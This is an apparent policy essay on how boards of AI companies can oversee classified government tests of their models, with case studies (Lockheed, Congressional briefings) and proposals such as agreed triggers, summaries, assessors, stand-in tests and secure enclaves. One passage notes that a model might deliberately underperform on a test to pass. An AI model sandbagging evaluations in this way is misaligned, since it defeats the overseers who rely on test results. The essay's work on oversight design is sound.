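Having a committee for classified business didn't save Lockheed Martin from very large losses on a classified aircraft programme. When a company expects a contract to lose money, accounting rules require it to record the whole expected loss as soon as the loss becomes evident. Lockheed did this repeatedly:

| Announced | Loss recorded | Public explanation |
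|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $80 million | Costs were higher than expected |
| January 2025 | $555 million | The programme needed more engineering and integration work |
| July 2025 | $950 million | Problems with design, integration and testing had grown |

The October figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed CEO Accused of Insider Trading in Investor Lawsuit* (2025), which doesn't name the programme but seems to refer to the same one. By the third quarter of 2025, losses on the programme had reached $1.8 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Takes Fixed Price, Production Lot Charges on “P958” Program*.

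In July, Lockheed Martin (2025) said it had completed a comprehensive review and changed its processes and approach to testing. Its chief executive, Jim Taiclet, said the programme's team had "discovered new insights in the quarter" (Montalbano, 2025, *Lockheed takes $950M loss on classified program in second quarter*). But he couldn't tell investors how many years remained on the fixed-price part of the contract, under which Lockheed has to absorb extra costs, because the number was classified. Robert Stallard, an analyst, called the programme the "biggest worry" and pointed out that Lockheed couldn't give details of the problems (Breaking Defense, 2025, *Lockheed records $1.6B in losses*). The company's shares fell almost 11% that day.

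Investors therefore learned the size of the problem but very little about its cause. They could also tell that Lockheed's earlier estimates had been much too low, because each charge was supposed to cover all the losses the company then expected. An uncleared overseer of an AI company could similarly track whether management's past assurances had held up, even without knowing what they were based on.

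It isn't publicly known what the directors on the committee knew, or when. Shareholders filed lawsuits in September 2025 and May 2026 against current and former directors and executives, accusing them of breaching their duties to the company. In the first, shareholders alleged that the defendants had not told them about weak controls for reviewing programme requirements. A separate class action accuses the company and senior managers of misleading investors. Lockheed Martin (2026) said it did not expect the cases to have a material effect on its finances.

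Secrecy could make such claims hard to prove or defend against. In its annual report for 2025, Lockheed Martin warned that security requirements limit what it can say about its classified contracts, "including any specific risks, disputes and claims". A shareholder trying to show that a director ignored a warning may be unable to see the warning, and the director may be unable to describe how he or she responded. A cleared AI overseer could face the same difficulty after a disaster.

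The case is only weak evidence against cleared committees. The members may have pushed for the reviews that uncovered the losses, or they may have missed the problem. The losses might also have been larger without them.

AI companies would probably find it harder to rely on such a committee than Lockheed does. Lockheed had to report a secret engineering problem as a dollar figure that everyone could understand, but no similar rule requires an AI company to publish a measure of how dangerous its model is. Lockheed's customer also has access to the secrets and can demand changes if the aircraft doesn't work, but if an AI model helps someone build a weapon, nobody could lawfully have warned most of the victims.

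### Secret briefings in Congress

Members of Congress don't need clearances because their office gives them access to secrets, but the executive branch sometimes briefs only a few of them. Federal law allows the President to limit notice of some covert actions to the "Gang of Eight", which is made up of the party leaders in both chambers and each party's senior member on each of the two intelligence committees.

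The "Gang of Four" includes only the senior intelligence committee members. They generally get spoken briefings on other very sensitive activities, such as ways of collecting intelligence (Rollins and Lange 2012, *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications*). No statute provides for this practice.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA began to monitor, without warrants, some international communications of people in the United States. The Bush administration at first told only the Gang of Four, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*.

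Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on the programme in July 2003. That day he wrote a letter by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney, saying that he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney" and complaining of "my inability to consult staff or counsel on my own" (reprinted in Media Matters, 2006). Rockefeller felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, let alone endorse it, and kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices. The programme continued, and the public learned of it only when *The New York Times* reported it in December 2005.

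Jane Harman, a Democratic member of the House, similarly complained that nobody had told the group the programme departed from the surveillance law Congress had passed. Officials had told Harman and the others not to discuss the programme with staff or colleagues, and had assured them that government lawyers regularly reviewed it. Harman could consult outside constitutional experts only after the newspaper's report, and she made her complaint then.

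Rockefeller and Harman had the access that an uncleared trustee lacks, but they still had to rely on the administration's account because they couldn't ask an independent expert. A cleared AI director could easily be in the same position. Nakasone can presumably judge a cyber finding, but he might be no better than any other director at judging an answer about weapon design. A cleared overseer would therefore also need cleared advisers for at least some findings.

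Restricting access can also give too much influence to the people who have it. A CIA history of Congress's use of intelligence describes an earlier period in which the few members with access could defend their positions by telling colleagues, in effect, "If you knew what I know". Colleagues had no good way to tell whether a member was right, mistaken or bluffing. A cleared trustee who wanted to remove a director could make the same appeal, and the other trustees would have to defer or risk ignoring a real danger.

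Congress addressed a small part of the problem in 2010. If the President limits notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight, he must tell the other intelligence committee members that he has done so and give them a general description. An AI company's board could ask for a similar rule in a testing agreement, so that the other directors would at least know when their cleared colleagues had been briefed. The government would have to agree to disclose even that.

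### What could a cleared overseer do?

An independent overseer with access to a classified finding could stop a chief executive from quietly ignoring it. Suppose the chief executive tells the board that safeguards have dealt with a model's nuclear risk, but the NNSA has found that they haven't. Nobody else on the board can object if they haven't seen the finding. A director who had seen it could vote against the release and ask the NNSA whether the company had understood the result. Most of the benefit might come from the executive anticipating this and giving the board a more honest account.

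The other directors could also learn something from an unexplained vote. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that before a vote, the uncleared directors think there is a 10% chance that a serious classified finding exists. If one does, their cleared colleague will vote to delay the release 90% of the time. If none exists, the colleague will still vote for a delay 20% of the time, for ordinary reasons. Out of 1,000 such votes:

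- A serious finding exists in 100 cases, and the colleague votes for a delay in 90 of them.
- No serious finding exists in 900 cases, and the colleague votes for a delay in 180 of them.

The colleague therefore votes for a delay 270 times, and there is a serious finding in 90 of those cases, or one in three. If the colleague asked for a delay in only 5% of the cases without a serious finding, the share would rise to two in three. An unexplained vote for delay is therefore much stronger evidence of a serious finding when it comes from someone who seldom objects.

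The more the other directors can infer from a cleared director's vote, the closer the vote comes to revealing that a classified finding exists. A cautious security officer might advise the cleared director to abstain, but abstaining could be just as revealing. The agency should settle before the briefing how the director may vote and what he or she may say, because otherwise the director may be afraid to use the information.

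A company should also have more than one cleared overseer. Two could discuss the finding with each other, which would partly answer Rockefeller's complaint. If both voted for a delay, their colleagues would have less reason to suspect a misunderstanding or a personal grudge. The two votes wouldn't be independent evidence, though, because both overseers would have seen the same finding and probably heard the same officials explain it.

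### Who controls the clearance?

The government can take a clearance away. The industrial security rules require a company to cut off an employee's access as soon as officials suspend or revoke that person's eligibility. Holders of temporary clearances have even less protection. If officials withdraw one from a key manager who needs it, the manager can't appeal, and the company must remove the manager from that post or lose its own temporary clearance. Officials could therefore force out a director whose position required a clearance.

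President Trump used this power in April 2025 against Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had publicly rejected claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Trump revoked Krebs's clearance and ordered the suspension of clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. An AI overseer might reasonably worry that they and their colleagues would lose their clearances if the overseer opposed the government.

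Anthropic has sued the government over its treatment of the company, and a trustee might hesitate to support the company in that dispute if officials could respond by ending the trustee's access to test results. The company can't stop officials from doing this, but it could promise that no overseer would lose their seat solely for losing a clearance. It could also avoid relying on only one person with a clearance.

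Choosing overseers whom the government is likely to clear also has drawbacks. For nuclear findings, the company would have to choose US citizens. Recent officials are usually the quickest to clear, and they know how agencies express doubt in their reports. But they may share an agency's assumptions or be too willing to accept its reasons for secrecy.

When Nakasone joined OpenAI's board, Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, wrote "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" and argued that there was "only one reason" to appoint a former NSA director (Roytburg, 2024). But OpenAI had an obvious ordinary reason, since it needs to protect its models from some of the world's best hackers. A better objection is that the NSA now decides which models pass the government's cyber threshold, so Nakasone would be reviewing the work of an agency he led until early 2024.

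The shortage of candidates is probably less serious than it looks. Lockheed's committee includes people from telecommunications and oil, so an AI company could presumably find a suitable scientist or businessperson if it started early enough.

### Does a board need the details?

There is a good argument that overseers don't need clearances at all. A board decides whether to release a model, whether management followed a sound process, and who should run the company. OpenAI (2024) set up its safety committee to make recommendations on "critical safety and security decisions". Cubic's charter similarly describes its committee's role as "one of oversight" and leaves management to run classified work. Directors can do these jobs without knowing which weapon design questions a model answered correctly.

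Most directors couldn't judge a transcript from a classified evaluation even if they were cleared to read it. A bank executive with a clearance would still have to ask a weapons scientist whether it was alarming, and could just as well ask for the scientist's conclusion without seeing the transcript. Lockheed's uncleared directors, by contrast, could see that a $950 million loss was serious without knowing anything about the aircraft. Each additional person who sees a transcript also increases the risk of a leak.

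This argument is right about weapon details, but a board may still need the finding itself, because good procedures can lead to a bad decision. Management might follow every step of its policy, receive a classified warning, and release the model because it interpreted the warning too optimistically. A board that checked only the procedures would not detect that mistake.

To judge the decision, a board would still need to know:

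- **Who could use the model to cause harm, and how much it would help them.** A small benefit to a state weapons programme and a large benefit to an amateur might call for different safeguards.
- **What the testers recommended.** They might want the company to stop the release, limit it to certain customers, or fix a particular safeguard first.
- **Whether the company could reverse a mistake.** It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have already downloaded.
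- **What management did in response.** This includes when executives learned of the finding and why they departed from any recommendation.

An agency might be able to put all this in a few sentences, such as "With its safeguards on, the model would give significant help to a state weapons programme but little to an individual. We recommend delaying the release until we have tested a new safeguard. The company has agreed." An uncleared board could act on that statement, which contains nothing about how to make a weapon.

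The government may refuse to release even this statement, because it would reveal to a hostile state which model was worth stealing. In that case, the board would need at least one independent member with access to the finding. A cleared member would also be useful if the agency did release the statement, since officials can leave out doubts when they rewrite a secret assessment for a wider audience. The member could compare the statement with the original and ask the agency to correct anything misleading before the board voted.

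## How could a secret test result be checked without revealing it?

Several methods could let an uncleared overseer check part of a classified result without seeing the rest. An agency could release only a verdict that triggers an action agreed in advance, publish a summary written alongside the secret report, or let outside specialists with clearances vouch for the test. Open tests and secure computing could add evidence. The technical methods can prove that testers ran a particular test on a particular model, but someone still has to read the questions to judge whether they are good.

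### Agreed triggers

Before a test, the company and the agency could write down which verdict leads to which action. The board would approve the list while nobody knows the result, and afterwards the agency would need to release only the verdict. An invented list might look like this:

| Verdict | What the company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| A | Release the model as planned |
| B | Release it only to selected customers until the agency has tested another safeguard |
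| C | Hold the release, tighten security around the model's files, and retest within 60 days |

A director who hears "B" knows what has to happen next without learning what the model can do. The director can check whether management took that step, because release plans are normally the company's own information. The board also debates acceptable risk early, before a launch date and a lot of revenue depend on the answer.

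Executive Order 14409 already works a little like this. The threshold for a covered frontier model is secret, but the consequence of crossing it is public. A participating company gives the government up to 30 days' access to the model. This requirement covers only who gets access, not what the company should do if the model is dangerous.

Government purchasing is a closer precedent. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memo from a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, recommends that agencies decide what results they expect before testing a model, then compare them with the actual results. It also suggests writing acceptable failure rates into contracts. The memo is about whether models the government uses will stay reliable and controllable, but the same kind of contract term would work for dangerous capabilities, and the exact pass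 mark could go in a classified annex.

The main objection is that testers may find something nobody put on the list, which is quite likely in red-teaming. The list could include a catch-all entry, so that any other serious finding leads to a fixed pause and a notice to the board. This is crude, but the board would at least know that the testers had found something the ordinary verdicts didn't cover.

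Officials might also object that verdict C shows a hostile state which model to steal. The company could tighten security before anyone announces the verdict. It could also hold back every new model for the same short period, so that a short delay would reveal nothing. A long delay would still attract attention, but so would almost any serious response to a classified finding.

Triggers don't correct a wrong verdict. Apollo Research points out that a model might deliberately underperform in a test, and that failing to find a problem doesn't prove there isn't one. A model that held back would get an A. The memo therefore also recommends testing whether the controls around a model would contain it if the other tests missed something. A board could insist on such controls for every verdict, including A.

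### Summaries written alongside the secret report

Some boards will want more information than a single letter provides. The testers could write an unclassified summary at the same time as the classified report, which is easier than removing the secrets from a finished document. Executive Order 13526 already directs officials to do something similar where practicable, either by moving classified material into an addendum or by preparing a version that more people can read. Intelligence agencies also use "tearlines", passages that give the substance of a secret report to readers with less access while leaving out sources and methods.

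If the testers finish the summary before anyone decides whether to release the model, they have less reason to slant it towards the decision. The summary should also have the same headings for every model, such as the kind of user the testers had in mind, whether the safeguards were on, how confident the testers were and whether anyone disagreed. Readers of the public Iraq estimate couldn't tell that a box of confidence levels was missing, but they would have seen a blank if the estimate had followed a fixed form.

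Officials could still fill in the form misleadingly. One partial remedy is a declassification review, in which an agency reconsiders whether a document needs to stay secret. Under Executive Order 13526, anyone can request a review and can eventually appeal to a panel from several agencies. A summary that gave the classified report's title and date would let a trustee specify which document to submit for review.

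But reviews are slow. Agencies normally have up to a year to decide, and the company may have released several newer models by then. Nuclear-weapon information also goes through the Energy Department's separate process. A review therefore wouldn't help much with a pending release, but it could show whether earlier summaries were honest. If a trustee learned that last year's summary had left out a serious disagreement, they would have good reason to discount this year's. Testers who expected a review might also write more carefully. A testing agreement could set a faster deadline and assign the review to an official who had no part in the test.

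### Independent assessors with clearances

A verdict and a summary both come from the agency that ran the test. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, objected that the NSA director both sets the threshold for cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch mistakes. Liu proposed that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are research organisations that the government pays for and outside institutions run. Liu's examples include:

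- the MITRE National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

These centres already do AI and cybersecurity work for the agencies involved and have secure facilities. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Liu accepts that another step would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

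The assessors would sit between the developers and the agencies, which would still make the final decision. The agencies would therefore presumably receive the assessors' opinion, and a company's directors would hear about it only if someone passed it on. Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services for its own use. But a cloud company generally hires its own FedRAMP assessor, so it gets to read the assessment. A centre working for the Pentagon would not have Anthropic or OpenAI as a client, which would make it more independent of them but also remove that reason to report to them.

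An agency could fix this by asking the centre for a second, unclassified opinion addressed to the company's board. It might read: "We examined the questions and the grading. The test would probably catch a model that could seriously help a state weapons programme. One of our five reviewers disagreed with the verdict." The board could then judge how much weight to give a bare "no concern" verdict.

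The centres are less independent of the government than of the companies. The Pentagon funds the ones Liu names, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Carnegie Mellon may also have a conflict of interest, because Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, works there. That problem is easy to avoid by having another centre assess OpenAI's models. The dependence on the Pentagon is harder to avoid, although a centre that endorsed a bad test would risk its reputation with its other sponsors.

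The national laboratories, whose specialists may have written the questions, are the natural assessors for AI tests on nuclear topics. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design US nuclear explosives, already review each other's work on warheads, so one could review a test the other designed. But both work for the NNSA and might share its assumptions.

A Senate bill proposed on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025) would set up a classified testing programme in the Energy Department. The text on Congress.wiki calls for "classified, independent third-party assessments" where feasible, and for a formal report to each company tested. The bill hasn't become law.

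*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A board could ask management to choose an auditor that already has a facility clearance, and to let the auditor report directly to the board. The auditor could then ask the agency for access to a classified test, though the agency would still have to agree.

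### Open stand-in tests

An overseer could rely less on the agency if an open test gave roughly the same answer as the secret one. Specialists with clearances would run both tests on the same models and look for a score on the open test below which no model had a worrying result on the secret one. The agency would publish only that cut-off. Anyone could then run the open test on a new model.

No agency appears to have published such a cut-off. The NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators is a distant precedent.

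Suppose the specialists run both tests on 20 models (the numbers are invented). Eight score below 50% on the open test, and none of them is a concern on the secret test. Of the 12 that score higher, nine are a concern. The agency publishes 50% as the cut-off.

Eight models aren't enough to make this safe. Even if 31% of all models below the cut-off were dangerous, the specialists would have a 5% chance of finding none among eight. To rule out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence, they would need to test 59 models below the cut-off and find none of them dangerous. There may not be that many different frontier models. Adding older or partly trained versions wouldn't solve this, because versions of the same model are too similar to count as separate evidence.

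The open test would also become a worse predictor of the secret one over time. Suppose that models in the original group typically scored 20 points lower on the secret test than on the open one, and that the agency becomes concerned at a secret score of 30%, which corresponds to an open score of about 50%. A developer then trains its next model to avoid the topics in the open test, which lowers its open score by 15 points but doesn't change its other abilities. A model that would have scored 60% on the open test now scores 45% and passes, although it still scores 40% on the secret test.

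The open test can also produce false alarms. If its questions get into a model's training data, the model's score will rise without any increase in dangerous ability. New models may also become dangerous in ways the open test doesn't measure, for example by working for days without help. If each new generation had a 15% chance of breaking the match between the open and secret tests, the match would have only about a 52% chance of lasting four generations.

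The agency would therefore have to repeat both tests on some new models and announce whether the cut-off was still valid. An expiry date would be sensible, because otherwise people would probably keep using an old cut-off for as long as the results suited them.

Public stand-ins for secret tests seem more promising for cyber capabilities than for nuclear weapons, because testers can use artificial networks. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the UK AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week, warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The NSA could say how closely such public results track its own without releasing its tests. Governments would use these results as well as company boards, since CEPA reports that governments around the world don't want to depend on classified US assessments.

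An open nuclear test, by contrast, has to leave out the secret steps that matter most. Its results might match the classified test's only because generally capable models do well on both, in which case almost any good physics exam would work equally well. As models improved, they would all score above the cut-off, and the open test would no longer distinguish dangerous models from merely capable ones.

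### Secure enclaves

Keeping the stand-in questions private would slow their decay. But then either the company has to give the testers its model, or the testers have to send the company their questions. A secure enclave is meant to make both unnecessary. It is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted, so that even the owner of the machine shouldn't be able to read them. A test in an enclave goes roughly like this:

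1. The company and the testers agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and calculate the results.
2. The chip produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded, and both sides check it.
3. The company sends in its encrypted model and the testers send in their encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results to the agreed people.

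OpenMined, a non-profit, makes software for this called PySyft. In 2024 it tried the idea with staff from the British institute and Anthropic. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an open-source model anyone could already download, instead of Claude, and the institute supplied questions from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. Neither side risked a real secret, and OpenMined accepts that this fell short of the goal.

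Two pilots announced in 2026 used confidential material. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and then by Singapore's AI safety institute. AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes AI benchmarks, and the Singapore institute used its own. Neither tester could see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

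That is progress, and it answers a common complaint that companies can prepare for tests they have seen. But Flash-Lite is a small model, and Google has since released much stronger ones. The pilots don't show how well the method would work for the largest models or for long cyber tests in which a model uses many tools.

For an uncleared overseer, the most useful product would be a signed record of the test. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* describes the aim as confirming that both sides used the agreed material without revealing it. The record could show that:

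- the testers used the version of the model that the company said it had supplied
- the questions were the same ones they had used on last year's model
- the agreed program calculated the verdict, and nobody changed it afterwards

An enclave's record couldn't show that the questions were hard enough, that the reference answers were correct or that the model was trying. An easy test would produce an equally valid record. The record also can't verify grading done outside the enclave. If nuclear specialists have to read and judge the answers, the sealed part of the process ends when they open the transcripts. Enclaves are better suited to cyber tasks that a program can score.

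The government would also need more than an enclave before putting classified questions on a commercial server. Researchers with physical access to machines have extracted secrets from some enclaves, and both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The NNSA already protects its questions by running Claude on Top Secret servers, so an enclave would mainly protect Anthropic's model and create the record. US officials are looking into the technology through NIST, the standards institute that includes CAISI, which is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the testers' data.

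### The precedent from nuclear disarmament

Arms inspectors have a similar problem. They need to confirm that a warhead is real before its owner dismantles it, but the owner can't let them learn its design. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *Nature* that adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without giving them any other information.

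The inspectors choose a reference warhead, for example from a missile in service, so they have good reason to think it is genuine. The owner then secretly loads a set of detectors with counts chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total. A beam of neutrons passes through the object being tested and adds to those counts. If 300 neutrons should get through at one spot and 700 at another, the owner loads 700 and 300, and a genuine warhead brings both to about 1,000. The inspectors then see the same total everywhere and learn nothing about what is inside.

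If the object is a fake that lets 450 neutrons through at the first spot, the total there is about 1,150. A count of 1,000 typically varies by chance by only about 32, so the difference is obvious. The owner might try to hide the difference by loading different counts for the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors randomly decide which set of detectors goes with the reference warhead and which with the object they are checking. An owner who cheats has a one in two chance of getting caught each round, and only about a 3% chance of getting through five. Researchers later demonstrated the basic method with blocks of ordinary metal.

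This method can only show whether two objects are the same. Overseers of an AI company need to check whether the model it released is the same one the government tested, which they can do with software instead of neutrons. A program can calculate a short code from a model's files, and the code will change if anything in the files does. The testers could record this code, and an outside reviewer could later compare it with the code of the released model. Neither would have to reveal the test result.

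The comparison would be too strict about small changes. Companies often make these after a test, such as by adding safety training, and any change would produce a different code. Management would then have to explain what had changed, which is a reasonable request.

The inspectors can trust their reference because a country has strong reason to put real warheads on its missiles. A director has no equivalent reason to trust a set of secret questions, so someone with a clearance still has to read them. A computerised record would therefore work best alongside an assessor's opinion.

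### What the three bills would require

Congress could make some of these arrangements compulsory. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI and MONITOR bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but the three differ on who would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe them as follows:

| Bill | Who tests the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding safety standards |
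| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Require approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise incident reporting and more transparency from companies. Representative Celeste Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. He had earlier supported independent monitors inside AI companies who would evaluate and report risks (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

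Earlier versions of the FRONTIER Act give a better idea of who might receive the reports. Under a June 2026 draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, outside auditors would have reported to CAISI, and state attorneys general could have asked for copies. The July version required annual audits. It let companies withhold sensitive material from the public but not from the regulator, and exempted the assessment reports from freedom of information requests, according to PolicyRisk. It also provided for a study of whether the verifiers were independent, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The revised bill may handle all this differently. It already differs on state law, leaving stronger state laws in place, while the July version would have overridden some state laws, according to BillTrack50.

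These earlier versions sent the reports to officials. Neither the SAFE sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills mentions company boards. A director could presumably read an ordinary audit if the company received a copy, but the usual limits on access would apply to a classified finding.

Who does the testing also affects how well each bill would work with secret evidence. The SAFE AI Act is probably the best suited to classified tests, because its government evaluators can get clearances through their jobs. But they would work for the regulator, and the board would depend on what the regulator chose to share. Private verifiers might be more willing to talk to a board, but they would need clearances and an agency's agreement before they could see classified information.

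Some senators have also had trouble getting answers. In August 2026, Kirsten Gillibrand, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four colleagues pressed the administration about its opaque standards for judging models (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A short amendment to any of the three bills could help company overseers by requiring the testing agency to send the board an unclassified verdict on every model, always in the same form, with an assessor's opinion of the test. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act soon, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so a board that wants such a verdict sooner will have to get that requirement written into the company's next testing agreement.
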